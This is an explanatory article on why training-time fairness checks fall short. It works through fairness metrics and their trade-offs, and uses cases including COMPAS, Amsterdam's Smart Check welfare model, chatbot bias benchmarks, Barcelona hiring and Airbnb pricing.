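# Responsible AI from design to deployment: why fairness checks at training time are not enough

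## What fairness checks measure and the stages of an AI system's life

Responsible AI is the work of finding, preventing and correcting harm from AI systems, including unfair treatment of groups of people. This harm includes allocative harm, where a system withholds money, a job or an opportunity from people because of their group, and representational harm, where a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group even if nobody loses anything measurable. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) uses "responsible AI" for systems whose builders try to minimise both kinds of harm.

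A fairness check compares a model's results across groups of people, usually on stored test data before release. Galinkin counts fairness metrics among the dominant approaches in responsible AI but says they rarely remove all of the harm a system does. They fall short partly because of how they are calculated and partly because of when teams apply them.

### The life cycle of a loan-screening model

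*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows a hypothetical loan-approval system from its data to its use. In a variant of that example, a bank wants a model that flags applicants likely to default, so that staff can examine their applications and perhaps refuse them.

The life cycle starts when someone at the bank chooses default as the outcome to predict. The team then chooses a target population (such as past applicants or everyone in the state with a credit card), draws a sample from it, and decides what to record: income, debt history, occupation, and whether the person repaid an earlier loan, which is the label the model will learn to predict. From a thousand records, the team might use 600 for training and 100 for choosing between candidate versions of the model, and set aside 300 for the final test. In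 training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible on average.

The fairness check usually happens at the testing stage, on those 300 records, which is a small sample. A group that makes up 5% of it has 15 people. If 12 of them repaid their loans, one more or one fewer wrong flag changes the group's false positive rate by about eight percentage points.

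The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, so the bank also needs a threshold above which an application is flagged. The bank then releases the system, with an interface for staff and perhaps a way for applicants to appeal. From then on the model scores new applicants, who may not resemble the sample. The bank may later retrain the model on newer records, some of which exist only because of the model's own decisions, creating a feedback loop. Eventually the bank will retire the model.

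### The four measures

Each tested application falls into one of four categories. A true positive is a flagged applicant who defaults, and a false positive is a flagged applicant who repays. A true negative is an unflagged applicant who repays, and a false negative is an unflagged applicant who defaults. Suppose the bank tests its model on two groups of 1,000 people each. The base rate, the share of a group that has the property the model predicts (here, default), is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

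| | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | | 400 | 160 |
| False positives (FP) | | 100 | 40 |
| False negatives (FN) | | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives (TN) | | 400 | 760 |
| Share flagged (equal under statistical parity) | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 10% | 4% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 20% | 20% |

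Statistical parity holds when the model flags the same share of each group. It rests on the idea that belonging to a group should not change a person's chance of selection, whatever the records show about outcomes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, and hard to justify for predicting crime. US employment law has a rough version, the four-fifths rule, which counts a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule as a general convention in fairness research today. The bank leaves 50% of group A and 80% of group B unflagged, a ratio of 62.5%, so it would fail the rule.

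The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those who should not be flagged. Someone who would repay a loan should run the same risk of a wrong flag in either group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, defend a closely related condition on the ground that people in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

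The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong. If it were higher for group A than for group B, a loan officer would have reason to take group A's flags less seriously, and so to treat two flagged applicants differently because of their group.

The false positive share is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. The false positive rate divides the same number by only the people who should not be flagged, so the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that should not be flagged. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam chose the false positive share for a welfare-fraud model because of how an unfounded investigation affects people.

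So the bank can truthfully report that its flags are equally reliable in both groups, even though creditworthy applicants in group A are wrongly flagged four times as often as those in the other group.

### Why the measures conflict

That factor of four follows from the base rates. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for the share of true cases that the model catches, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flags that are right, which is one minus the false discovery rate. In a group of n people the model catches TPR × p × n true cases. For each right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × n people who should not be flagged gives the identity that Chouldechova published, in slightly different notation:

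FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If PPV and TPR are both 80% for two groups, a group with a base rate of 50% has a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, while a group with a base rate of 20% has a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. This gap can arise even if the code is unbiased.

Chouldechova worked this out because of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right in Chouldechova's data, which covered 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.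 By the identity, if PPV and TPR were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The rest of the gap is consistent with COMPAS also labelling a larger share of reoffenders high-risk among Black defendants than among white ones.

The impossibility result is that the measures cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. For yes-or-no flags, if PPV and TPR are equal across groups, false positive rates must differ unless the model makes no wrong flags or no right ones. Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for risk scores. Their three conditions are that a score of, say, 0.3 means a 30% chance in each group, that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and that people who lack it also get the same average score in both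 groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, whether an algorithm or a human official assigns the scores.

The theorem doesn't imply that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, although Lighthouse Reports describes the situation that way, comparing it to a game of whack-a-mole. The bank's own figures supply a counterexample. If the bank dropped 300 of group A's 500 flags at random, 160 right flags and 40 wrong ones would remain, the same as in group B. The share flagged, the false positive share and the false discovery rate would then be equal, and the gap in false positive rates would shrink from fifteen points to three (8% against 5%). The groups would be no further apart on any of the four measures. But the model would catch 32% of the defaulters in group A and still 80% in group B, which would be expensive for the bank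 and, on some views, unfair in its own right.

Allowing small gaps between groups also makes it easier to satisfy several fairness criteria at once. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of error rates that would satisfy three supposedly incompatible criteria together. When the criteria had to hold exactly, 3,640 combinations on their grid qualified, all with equal base rates. When gaps of up to ten percentage points were allowed, 199,314 did. At a tolerance of five points, many combinations still qualified as long as base rates differed by less than twenty points. They also searched for solutions in five real datasets. For predicting employment among men and women (base rates of 49% and 44%), they found one for any number of people the model had to select. For a Ukrainian school test in German, with rural and urban base rates of 27%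 and 9%, they found none. But their search used the known outcomes to pick people, so it proves only that a suitable selection exists, and a model that has to predict the outcomes may not find it. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, come closer to practice. They adjusted the outputs of trained models and improved results on several fairness definitions together, with little loss of performance.

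Another limit is that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, even when base rates are equal, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem*. Each criterion compares one average between groups, and groups that match on every listed average can still differ on another. The paper's standard is strict because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible violation, even one that no decision depends on. Still, passing the checks supports a claim only about the measures on the list. Choosing those measures is a moral decision, and Chouldechova makes the same point in calling fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

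### Where a team can correct a model

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of Suresh and Guttag's framework, groups the remedies for a failed fairness check by whether they change the data, the training objective, or the decision threshold.

Reweighting adjusts the training data by giving some examples more influence than others. Across the bank's two groups combined, 35% of people default. In group A, each defaulter is counted as 0.7 of a person and each repayer as 1.3. In group B, each defaulter is counted as 1.75 and each repayer as about 0.81. These weights bring the default rate in both groups to 35%. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate group A, or features that stand in for it, with default.

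To change the training objective, the team adds a penalty, so that the algorithm minimises prediction error plus some multiple of the gap between the groups, such as the gap in false positive rates, instead of prediction error alone. Someone has to choose the multiple, which determines how much accuracy the bank will give up for equality.

Threshold correction changes the cutoff for one group without changing the model. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5%, the bank would raise that group's cutoff until only 25 of its 500 creditworthy applicants scored above it, but it would then miss more defaulters. The correction is quick and needs no retraining, but the bank must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Two people with the same score may also get different answers, and people who want a score to mean the same thing for every group object to this.

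All of these methods rely on the labels being correct. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a hiring study in which researchers resampled the data, a method similar to reweighting, until base rates were equal across groups. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study, in which matched applications differ only in the applicant's apparent group, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

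### Fairness checks for chatbots

A chatbot mostly produces text, so there is often no flag to count and no single right answer. It is usually tested with a set of prepared questions instead. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) describes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) as the standard test. Each item describes two people who differ in a trait such as age, race or gender and asks a multiple-choice question about them, according to aiXamine's *BBQ* guide. For example, an item might describe a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old starting the same office job and ask which of them struggles with the software. In the ambiguous form, the text doesn't settle the matter, so the right answer is that one cannot tell. The clear form includes the deciding fact and tests whether the model follows that fact or the stereotype.

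Developers run such tests before release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, lists BBQ and a check of political even-handedness in a June 2026 system card (the test report that accompanies a new model). The even-handedness check compares how fully a model engages with opposing political views; Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a version with thousands of prompts. Another approach is to vary the user's name. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), researchers regenerated ChatGPT's replies to the same requests under different names and had a language model look for systematic differences.

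Scores on exam-style fairness tests can change substantially with the layout of the questions. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave questions from the BBQ bias benchmark to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 22 layouts that differed only in how the answer options looked and whether the answer came before or after the reasoning. One model, GLM 4.7 Flash, scored −0.145 on sexual orientation in one layout and +0.005 in another, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero is unbiased. These swings are small in absolute terms, but they were enough to reverse the apparent direction of bias and to move models from one end of a ranking to the other. Tang and colleagues propose observing how models behave in conversation instead, for example whether a model gives up its position more readily once it learns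 the other speaker's race or gender.

Results also depend on whether a question states a person's group outright. Wagh and Srivastava (2025), in *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not*, rewrote BBQ items so that names or cultural cues only implied the group, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 7%. Real users seldom state their group either. *HALF* (2025) aims to reflect real use more closely by building its tests from realistic tasks and giving bias in severe-harm settings three times the weight of bias in settings such as news summaries.

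### Where harm enters, and what a check can detect

Suresh and Guttag use the example of two colleagues at a hospital to show why developers need to find the source of a problem before trying to fix it. One builds a model to detect heart attacks, sees that it misses more cases in women, and improves it by adding more records of women. The other builds a model to rate job applicants from their résumés, finds that it rates women lower, and tries the same fix, but nothing changes. The labels in the hiring data were ratings by people, so the added records contained the same prejudice.

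Their framework distinguishes seven sources of harm. The table below shows where each one arises in the life cycle, with an example from the bank and a judgement on whether a check on stored test data would detect it.

| Source | Stage | In the loan model | Detectable before release on stored data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Choosing the problem, data | Past discrimination left one group poorer, so more of its members default | In part: the gap is visible, its injustice is not |
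| Representation bias | Data | The sample contains few rural applicants | Only if the test data contain enough of them |
| Measurement bias | Data | Branches in some districts record late payment as default more readily | No, since the test labels share the error |
| Aggregation bias | Training | One rule for salaried workers and farmers, though irregular income means something different for each | Yes, if the team compares those groups |
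| Learning bias | Training | The objective rewards overall accuracy, so errors on a small group hardly count | Yes, if the team compares those groups |
| Evaluation bias | Testing | The test records come from another region, or the report gives only an average | No, since the check itself is at fault |
| Deployment bias | Release and use | Staff use the default score to set interest rates | No |

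Even in the two cases where the answer is a plain yes, the check depends on sound labels and on someone having thought of the right groups. Measurement bias is probably the most misleading entry, because it also corrupts the base rates in Chouldechova's identity. The base rates of 51% and 39% in the COMPAS data come from records of new offences, and Suresh and Guttag point out that such records depend on arrests, which are more frequent where police patrol more heavily. Errors in the labels can make a fair model look unfair or an unfair model look fair.

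Commercial face analysis is a well-known example of evaluation bias. Images of dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common benchmark datasets, so a product could perform badly on them and still get a good overall score. Better test data can fix that problem, but deployment bias has no such fix before release because the harm comes from what people do with the output. Courts have used scores designed to predict reoffending to help decide the length of sentences, although nobody had tested the scores for that purpose. A study of risk assessment in Kentucky, cited by Suresh and Guttag, found that evaluating the tools in isolation had given an unrealistic picture of their benefits.

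## Why a model that passes its test can be unfair in use

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model that would pick out benefit applications for investigation. The first version failed the city's fairness check. The corrected version passed, and in 2023 staff used it on real applications. It wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, the reverse of the first version's errors, and the city stopped the project.

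The case is unusually well documented. The city released the model and ran journalists' tests on personal data it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains those tests and gives the error rates for each group.

### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payments can be late during an investigation. A city policy adviser told the Pulitzer Center for *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its Smart Check model to make the first selection instead of the caseworker, so that it could investigate fewer people and be right more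 often. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affected a score. Any application scoring above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, one employee there checked whether the flag was justified and a second investigated. A third, from another department, made the final decision.

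Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

Welfare recipients had a say through the Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021. Members objected to the use of year of birth as a risk factor, and the team removed age and some other variables. In March 2022 the council nevertheless told the city to stop, arguing that scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Removing variables could not answer that objection, because it would have applied even to an unbiased model. The city went ahead anyway, although its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with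 a crucial role in development.

### The first model's errors

In 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for that model and two rows calculated from them.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
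| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Base rate (derived) | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Share of true cases caught (derived) | 59.2% | 44.4% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants do worse on the false discovery rate.

Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the proportion of the group that should not have been flagged, and the rest is the base rate. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68 divided by 43.88 is 0.403, so 40.3% should not have been flagged and the base rate is 59.7%. For Dutch applicants, the base rate is 47.0%. Subtracting the wrong flags from all flags leaves the correct ones, which make up 35.36% of the non-Dutch group and 20.88% of the Dutch group. Dividing these figures by the base rates gives the share of true cases caught in each group.

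Chouldechova's identity shows where the gap in false positive rates comes from. The non-Dutch rate is 1.70 times the Dutch rate, and the difference in base rates alone would have made it 1.67 times as high. Two other effects nearly cancel out. The model caught a larger share of the true cases among non-Dutch applicants, which raises the ratio by a third, but its flags on them were more reliable, which lowers it by about a quarter. So most of the gap is what one would expect from any imperfect model if the base rates are real, which depends on the labels.

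The city's chosen measure was the false positive share, which was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. The model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

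### The correction and the pilot

The team reweighted the training data to weaken the link between a non-Western nationality and the label "investigation-worthy". After retraining, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the city's register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

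The correction also widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. The first increase was a consequence of this particular correction, although Lighthouse Reports treats it as mathematically inevitable. Smart Check's figures, like the bank's, provide a counterexample. Cancelling a random fifth of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants would have halved the gap in false positive rates, from 18 percentage points to 9, and nearly closed the gap in false positive shares, without changing the false discovery rates.

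In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than before, although the aim had been to reduce them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

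The city's account is milder. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may be based on different denominators, since a model can be wrong in a smaller share of its flags and still wrongly flag more people. Both accounts give the same reason for ending the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. He wanted about another year of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024.

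The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers. The city's own analysis had shown that their errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that stopping it also meant choosing a biased process.

### What could explain the reversal

One obvious possible cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. The largest known shift here is in the base rate. More than half of the training cases were positive, but the proportion in ordinary applications was probably closer to the 7% that caseworkers flagged.

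This matters for the threshold. If a score is a correct probability in data where half the cases are positive, the odds have to be rescaled for a population where fewer are:

odds in use = odds from the score × (odds of the base rate in use) / (odds of the base rate in training)

A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. The base rate was 50% in training, which gives odds of 1, but 7% in use, which gives odds of 0.075. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives odds of 0.096, so an applicant right at the threshold, whom the model rated as more likely than not to deserve investigation, would have had about a 9% chance of deserving it. To flag only people with a real probability of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation assumes that only the base rate changed, but it is consistent with the surplus of flags in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports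 also concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

The changed base rate should have produced the opposite bias, so it does not explain the reversal. If the corrected model had equal false positive shares for both groups on applications with the base rates in the table, its false positive rate would be about 31% higher for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller part of that group should not have been flagged. When nearly every application is in order, the false positive share and the false positive rate are almost the same. The model should therefore have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often in use, but the reverse happened.

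A change in the applicants is a more plausible explanation. The test applications dated from April 2021 to March 2022, when the pandemic was still disrupting work, and the pilot took place more than a year later. If Dutch applicants in 2023 had, for example, more addresses on file or more complicated assets, the same model would have given them higher scores. The low threshold could have made the disparity worse, because two groups can have equal shares of people above one cutoff and very unequal shares above another, depending on how their scores are spread.

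The city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, so the way staff applied the label could also have changed. In the first test the experts' judgements had no consequences, but in the pilot they determined whether somebody was investigated, and staff may have become more careful about confirming a flag. This would have reversed the bias only if they became more careful about women and Dutch nationals in particular. That is conceivable, because caseworkers had wrongly flagged those groups most, but it is only a guess.

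The 22% gap could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 80 men and about 98 women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about one time in thirty. The 22% gap is therefore weak or fairly good evidence of unequal treatment, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged in total. Lighthouse Reports also compared results for eight groupings, including three age cutoffs and two kinds of parenthood, and making more comparisons increases the probability of finding some gap by chance.

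The team may have overcorrected for nationality. It reweighted the data after seeing the first results, and if it tested the new weights on the same applications, it may have partly fitted the correction to peculiarities of that sample. Overcorrection is less plausible for gender, because the team never reweighted by gender and the bias against men remained after the correction.

The bad threshold probably explains the excess of investigations, and a mixture of changed applicants and chance probably explains the reversal, but we cannot tell from the evidence how much each contributed to the reversal. The city had trouble reproducing its own analysis. It could not recreate its split between training and test data, and the figures it gave the journalists for the corrected model differ slightly from those in its bias report. A larger pilot would have reduced the effect of chance, but it would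 also have exposed more people to a model that might discriminate.

### Outcomes known only for people who were selected

The city knew the outcome only for people it had investigated, and no correction for nationality could remove this problem from Smart Check's training data. Researchers call it the selective labels problem, and it arises wherever a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

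Selective labels can reverse a bias, so that the group staff treat more harshly looks safer. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 50 applications in each group are faulty. Caseworkers distrust group A and investigate 100 people on slight suspicion, finding 30 faulty applications. In group B they investigate 40 people on strong suspicion and find 24. In the records, the base rate is 30% for group A and 60% for group B, though the true rate is 5% in both. A model trained on these records will rate group B as twice as risky, because a larger share of the people investigated in group A were innocent.

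Something like this may have happened in Amsterdam. Caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, the Dutch base rate in the table is lower than the non-Dutch one, and the first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. This pattern fits the explanation, but it could also arise from a real difference between the groups or from investigators being quicker to confirm suspicions about foreigners. Only investigations of randomly chosen applicants could distinguish between these explanations.

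The same gap in knowledge affects the fairness check. When the model did not flag an application in the pilot, ordinary staff processed it and could still refer it to the investigators. If they noticed nothing either, a faulty application was counted as a correct decision. That distorts the false positive rate, whose denominator is everyone who should not be flagged, and distorts the share of true cases caught even more. Calculating the false positive share requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group. This is a practical argument for Amsterdam's choice of that measure, in addition to the city's moral one.

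### Fair parts that make an unfair whole

A fairness check usually examines one model, but the outcome for people depends on the whole system that model is part of. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that components that are fair individually can combine into an unfair system. One setting they study is competition for advertising space. Suppose an employer bids to show a job advertisement to half of all qualified people, whether or not they have small children. A shop selling baby products bids for parents, and outbids the employer for 60% of them and for 10% of everyone else. Qualified parents then see the job advertisement 20% of the time and other qualified people 45% of the time, even though each advertiser's bidding is fair by the standard of its own task.

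Selection stages that each pass a fairness test can also produce an unfair result when they follow one another. If a group passes each of three stages at 90% of the most favoured group's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the group's overall pass rate is 73% of the most favoured group's (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is below the 80% the rule requires.

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited this kind of sequence in a real hiring service. Barcelona's development agency, Barcelona Activa, matches job seekers with employers. An analyst turns a vacancy into search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns a list of profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist for the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022.

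Overall, men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes. Within the middle salary range, though, the service shortlisted women at 79% of the men's rate, just under the four-fifths threshold, and for women aged 46 to 55 the figure was 77%. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at less than a third of the men's rate, an uncertain estimate based on 285 records. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the data. Comparing selection rates cannot detect this kind of exclusion, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. The audit found it by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics.

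These gaps do not prove discrimination, because the data contained no qualifications or work experience and almost a quarter of the records lacked gender. The audit also could not determine how much of a gap came from the platform and how much from the analysts. TalentClue's maker did not disclose how it ranks profiles, Barcelona Activa did not record which people a search left out, and analysts kept no record of their reasons. The audit does show that a test of the platform alone would have covered two of the seven stages that Galdón-Clavell identifies. The date of a test would also have mattered, because the gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

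Smart Check was also a combined system. Staff reviewed the model's flags and could add referrals of their own, so an applicant's risk of an unfounded investigation depended on both the model and the staff. The first model and the caseworkers were biased in opposite directions, so their errors might partly have cancelled out, but after the reversal they were biased in the same direction.

### Chatbot benchmarks and realistic tasks

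The gap between test and use is even wider for chatbots, because people rarely ask them anything that resembles a benchmark question. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) took standard tests of whether a model associates occupations with a gender and built counterparts from three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, inventing user personas and composing exercises for learners of English. Scores on the standard tests had no significant correlation with scores on the realistic ones. Choosing the least biased model by the standard tests would have been no more likely than a random choice to identify the least biased model for the realistic tasks.

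Part of the reason may be that the benchmarks are noisy. Tang and colleagues found that changing only the layout of the questions could reverse the apparent direction of a model's bias, and a score that unstable cannot predict much. Realistic details also change what models do. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 decide which job applicants to interview. Earlier studies had suggested that an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias in such tests. The instruction stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, and where gaps appeared they favoured Black over white candidates and women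 over men.

Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently in the same test. But the two kinds of task still differ. A model can learn to recognise a BBQ question and decline to choose between the two people, while a hiring task presents one résumé at a time and requires a decision. Each answer may look reasonable to a recruiter, and the gap shows only when someone compares hundreds of them.

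## How the people who receive the output change the result

A fairness check measures a model's predictions, but the harm comes from what people do with them. In the loan example, the model wrongly flagged 20% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 5% in group B. Suppose loan officers refuse everyone flagged in group A but approve half of those flagged in group B, chosen roughly at random. They would then refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 2.5% in group B, so the gap would grow from fourfold to eightfold. The model's fairness check result would stay the same.

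People can change a system's effect through whether they use it, how closely they follow its advice, and whether they make exceptions more often for some groups than for others. Much of the evidence concerns simple scoring tools from the 2000s and 2010s, so it is a better guide to how people treat automated advice than to what current models can do.

### Who uses the tool

In November 2015 Airbnb introduced Smart Pricing, a free tool that sets a property's nightly rate from data such as the season and local demand. Hosts decide whether to switch it on. According to Tech Brew's *How Airbnb failed its own anti-discrimination team* (2021), the company built the tool partly to reduce the earnings gap between white and Black hosts.

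In *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021) followed 9,396 randomly selected properties, mostly in seven large US cities, from July 2015 to August 2017. During that time, 2,118 hosts adopted the tool (Carnegie Mellon University, *Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, 2021). The researchers inferred hosts' race from profile photos and compared how revenue changed for hosts who adopted the tool and those who didn't.

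Before Airbnb introduced its pricing tool, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with comparable properties. Both groups charged similar prices, but demand for Black hosts' properties was 20% lower, which the researchers attributed to bias among guests. Adopting the tool lowered the average price by 5.7% and raised daily revenue by 8.6%. Black adopters gained $13.92 a night and white adopters $5.22, because a price cut brought Black hosts more extra bookings, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *Racial revenue gap narrowed with AirBnb pricing algorithm*. The gap among adopters shrank by 71.3%. But Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt the tool, and the study found that the gap across all hosts grew.

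Invented figures show how both results can be true.

| | White hosts | Black hosts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily revenue before the tool | $100 | $88 | $12 |
| Daily revenue of adopters | $106 | $100 | $6 |
| Share of hosts who adopt | 50% | 20% | |
| Average for all hosts afterwards | $103 | $90.40 | $12.60 |

The tool halves the gap among its users and still widens the overall gap, because most of the people it would help most never switch it on. In general:

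change in the overall gap = (white adoption × white gain) − (Black adoption × Black gain)

In the table, Black adopters gain twice as much as white adopters, so the overall gap grows whenever Black hosts adopt at less than half the rate of white hosts.

Airbnb's real figures don't fit this explanation as well. With average gains of $5.22 for white hosts and $13.92 for Black hosts, the gap would grow only if Black hosts adopted the tool at less than 37.5% of the white rate, and they adopted it at 59% of that rate. On these averages alone, the overall gap should have narrowed slightly. Something else must have contributed to the reported widening, perhaps falling revenue among Black hosts who never used the tool. Sources also disagree on the size of the increase. Tech Brew reports that the gap grew from $19.80 to $23.70 a day, while ShortTermRentalz's *Adoption of Airbnb pricing feature linked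 to growing racial disparities* reports that it grew from $12.16 to $14.30. The finding that the gap narrowed among adopters is therefore better supported than the finding that it widened among all hosts.

A check of the algorithm's output would have found nothing to correct, since it recommended similar prices for equivalent properties regardless of the host's race. Study co-author Mehta argues in *Can AI address racial disparity in pricing?* that this equal treatment was a drawback, because most of the data came from white hosts and the recommended price was therefore closer to the best price for them. Mehta also reports that adoption was lowest among the Black hosts with the highest socioeconomic status, who had nothing to gain from the tool. The other three quarters of Black hosts could benefit from it, so promoting the tool to them would probably do more for equality than adjusting its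 prices again.

### How far judges follow a score

Many US courts give judges a risk score to consider when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial or how long a sentence should be. Judges are free to disregard the score.

In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges demand no money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that about 90% of cases had such scores, but that judges waived money bail in only 32% of those before the reform. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that judges waived it about 50% more often in these cases after the reform. By that estimate, they still demanded money in roughly half of these cases.

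Kentucky's judges had access to the risk levels before 2011, so the reform lets researchers separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of advice about what to do with it. Albright compared cases just below and just above the cutoff for the recommendation, before and after the reform. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, Albright found that the recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common in cases near the cutoff. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows official advice takes less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. So the advice attached to a score can change decisions even when the score stays the same, and a fairness check on the score would not detect this.

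Virginia's experience also suggests that judges use risk scores to protect themselves from criticism. In the early 2000s the state introduced one score to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from prison and another that could only lengthen the recommended sentences of sex offenders. Sentences for sex offenders nevertheless fell overall. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) suggests that a low score may have protected judges politically when they were lenient.

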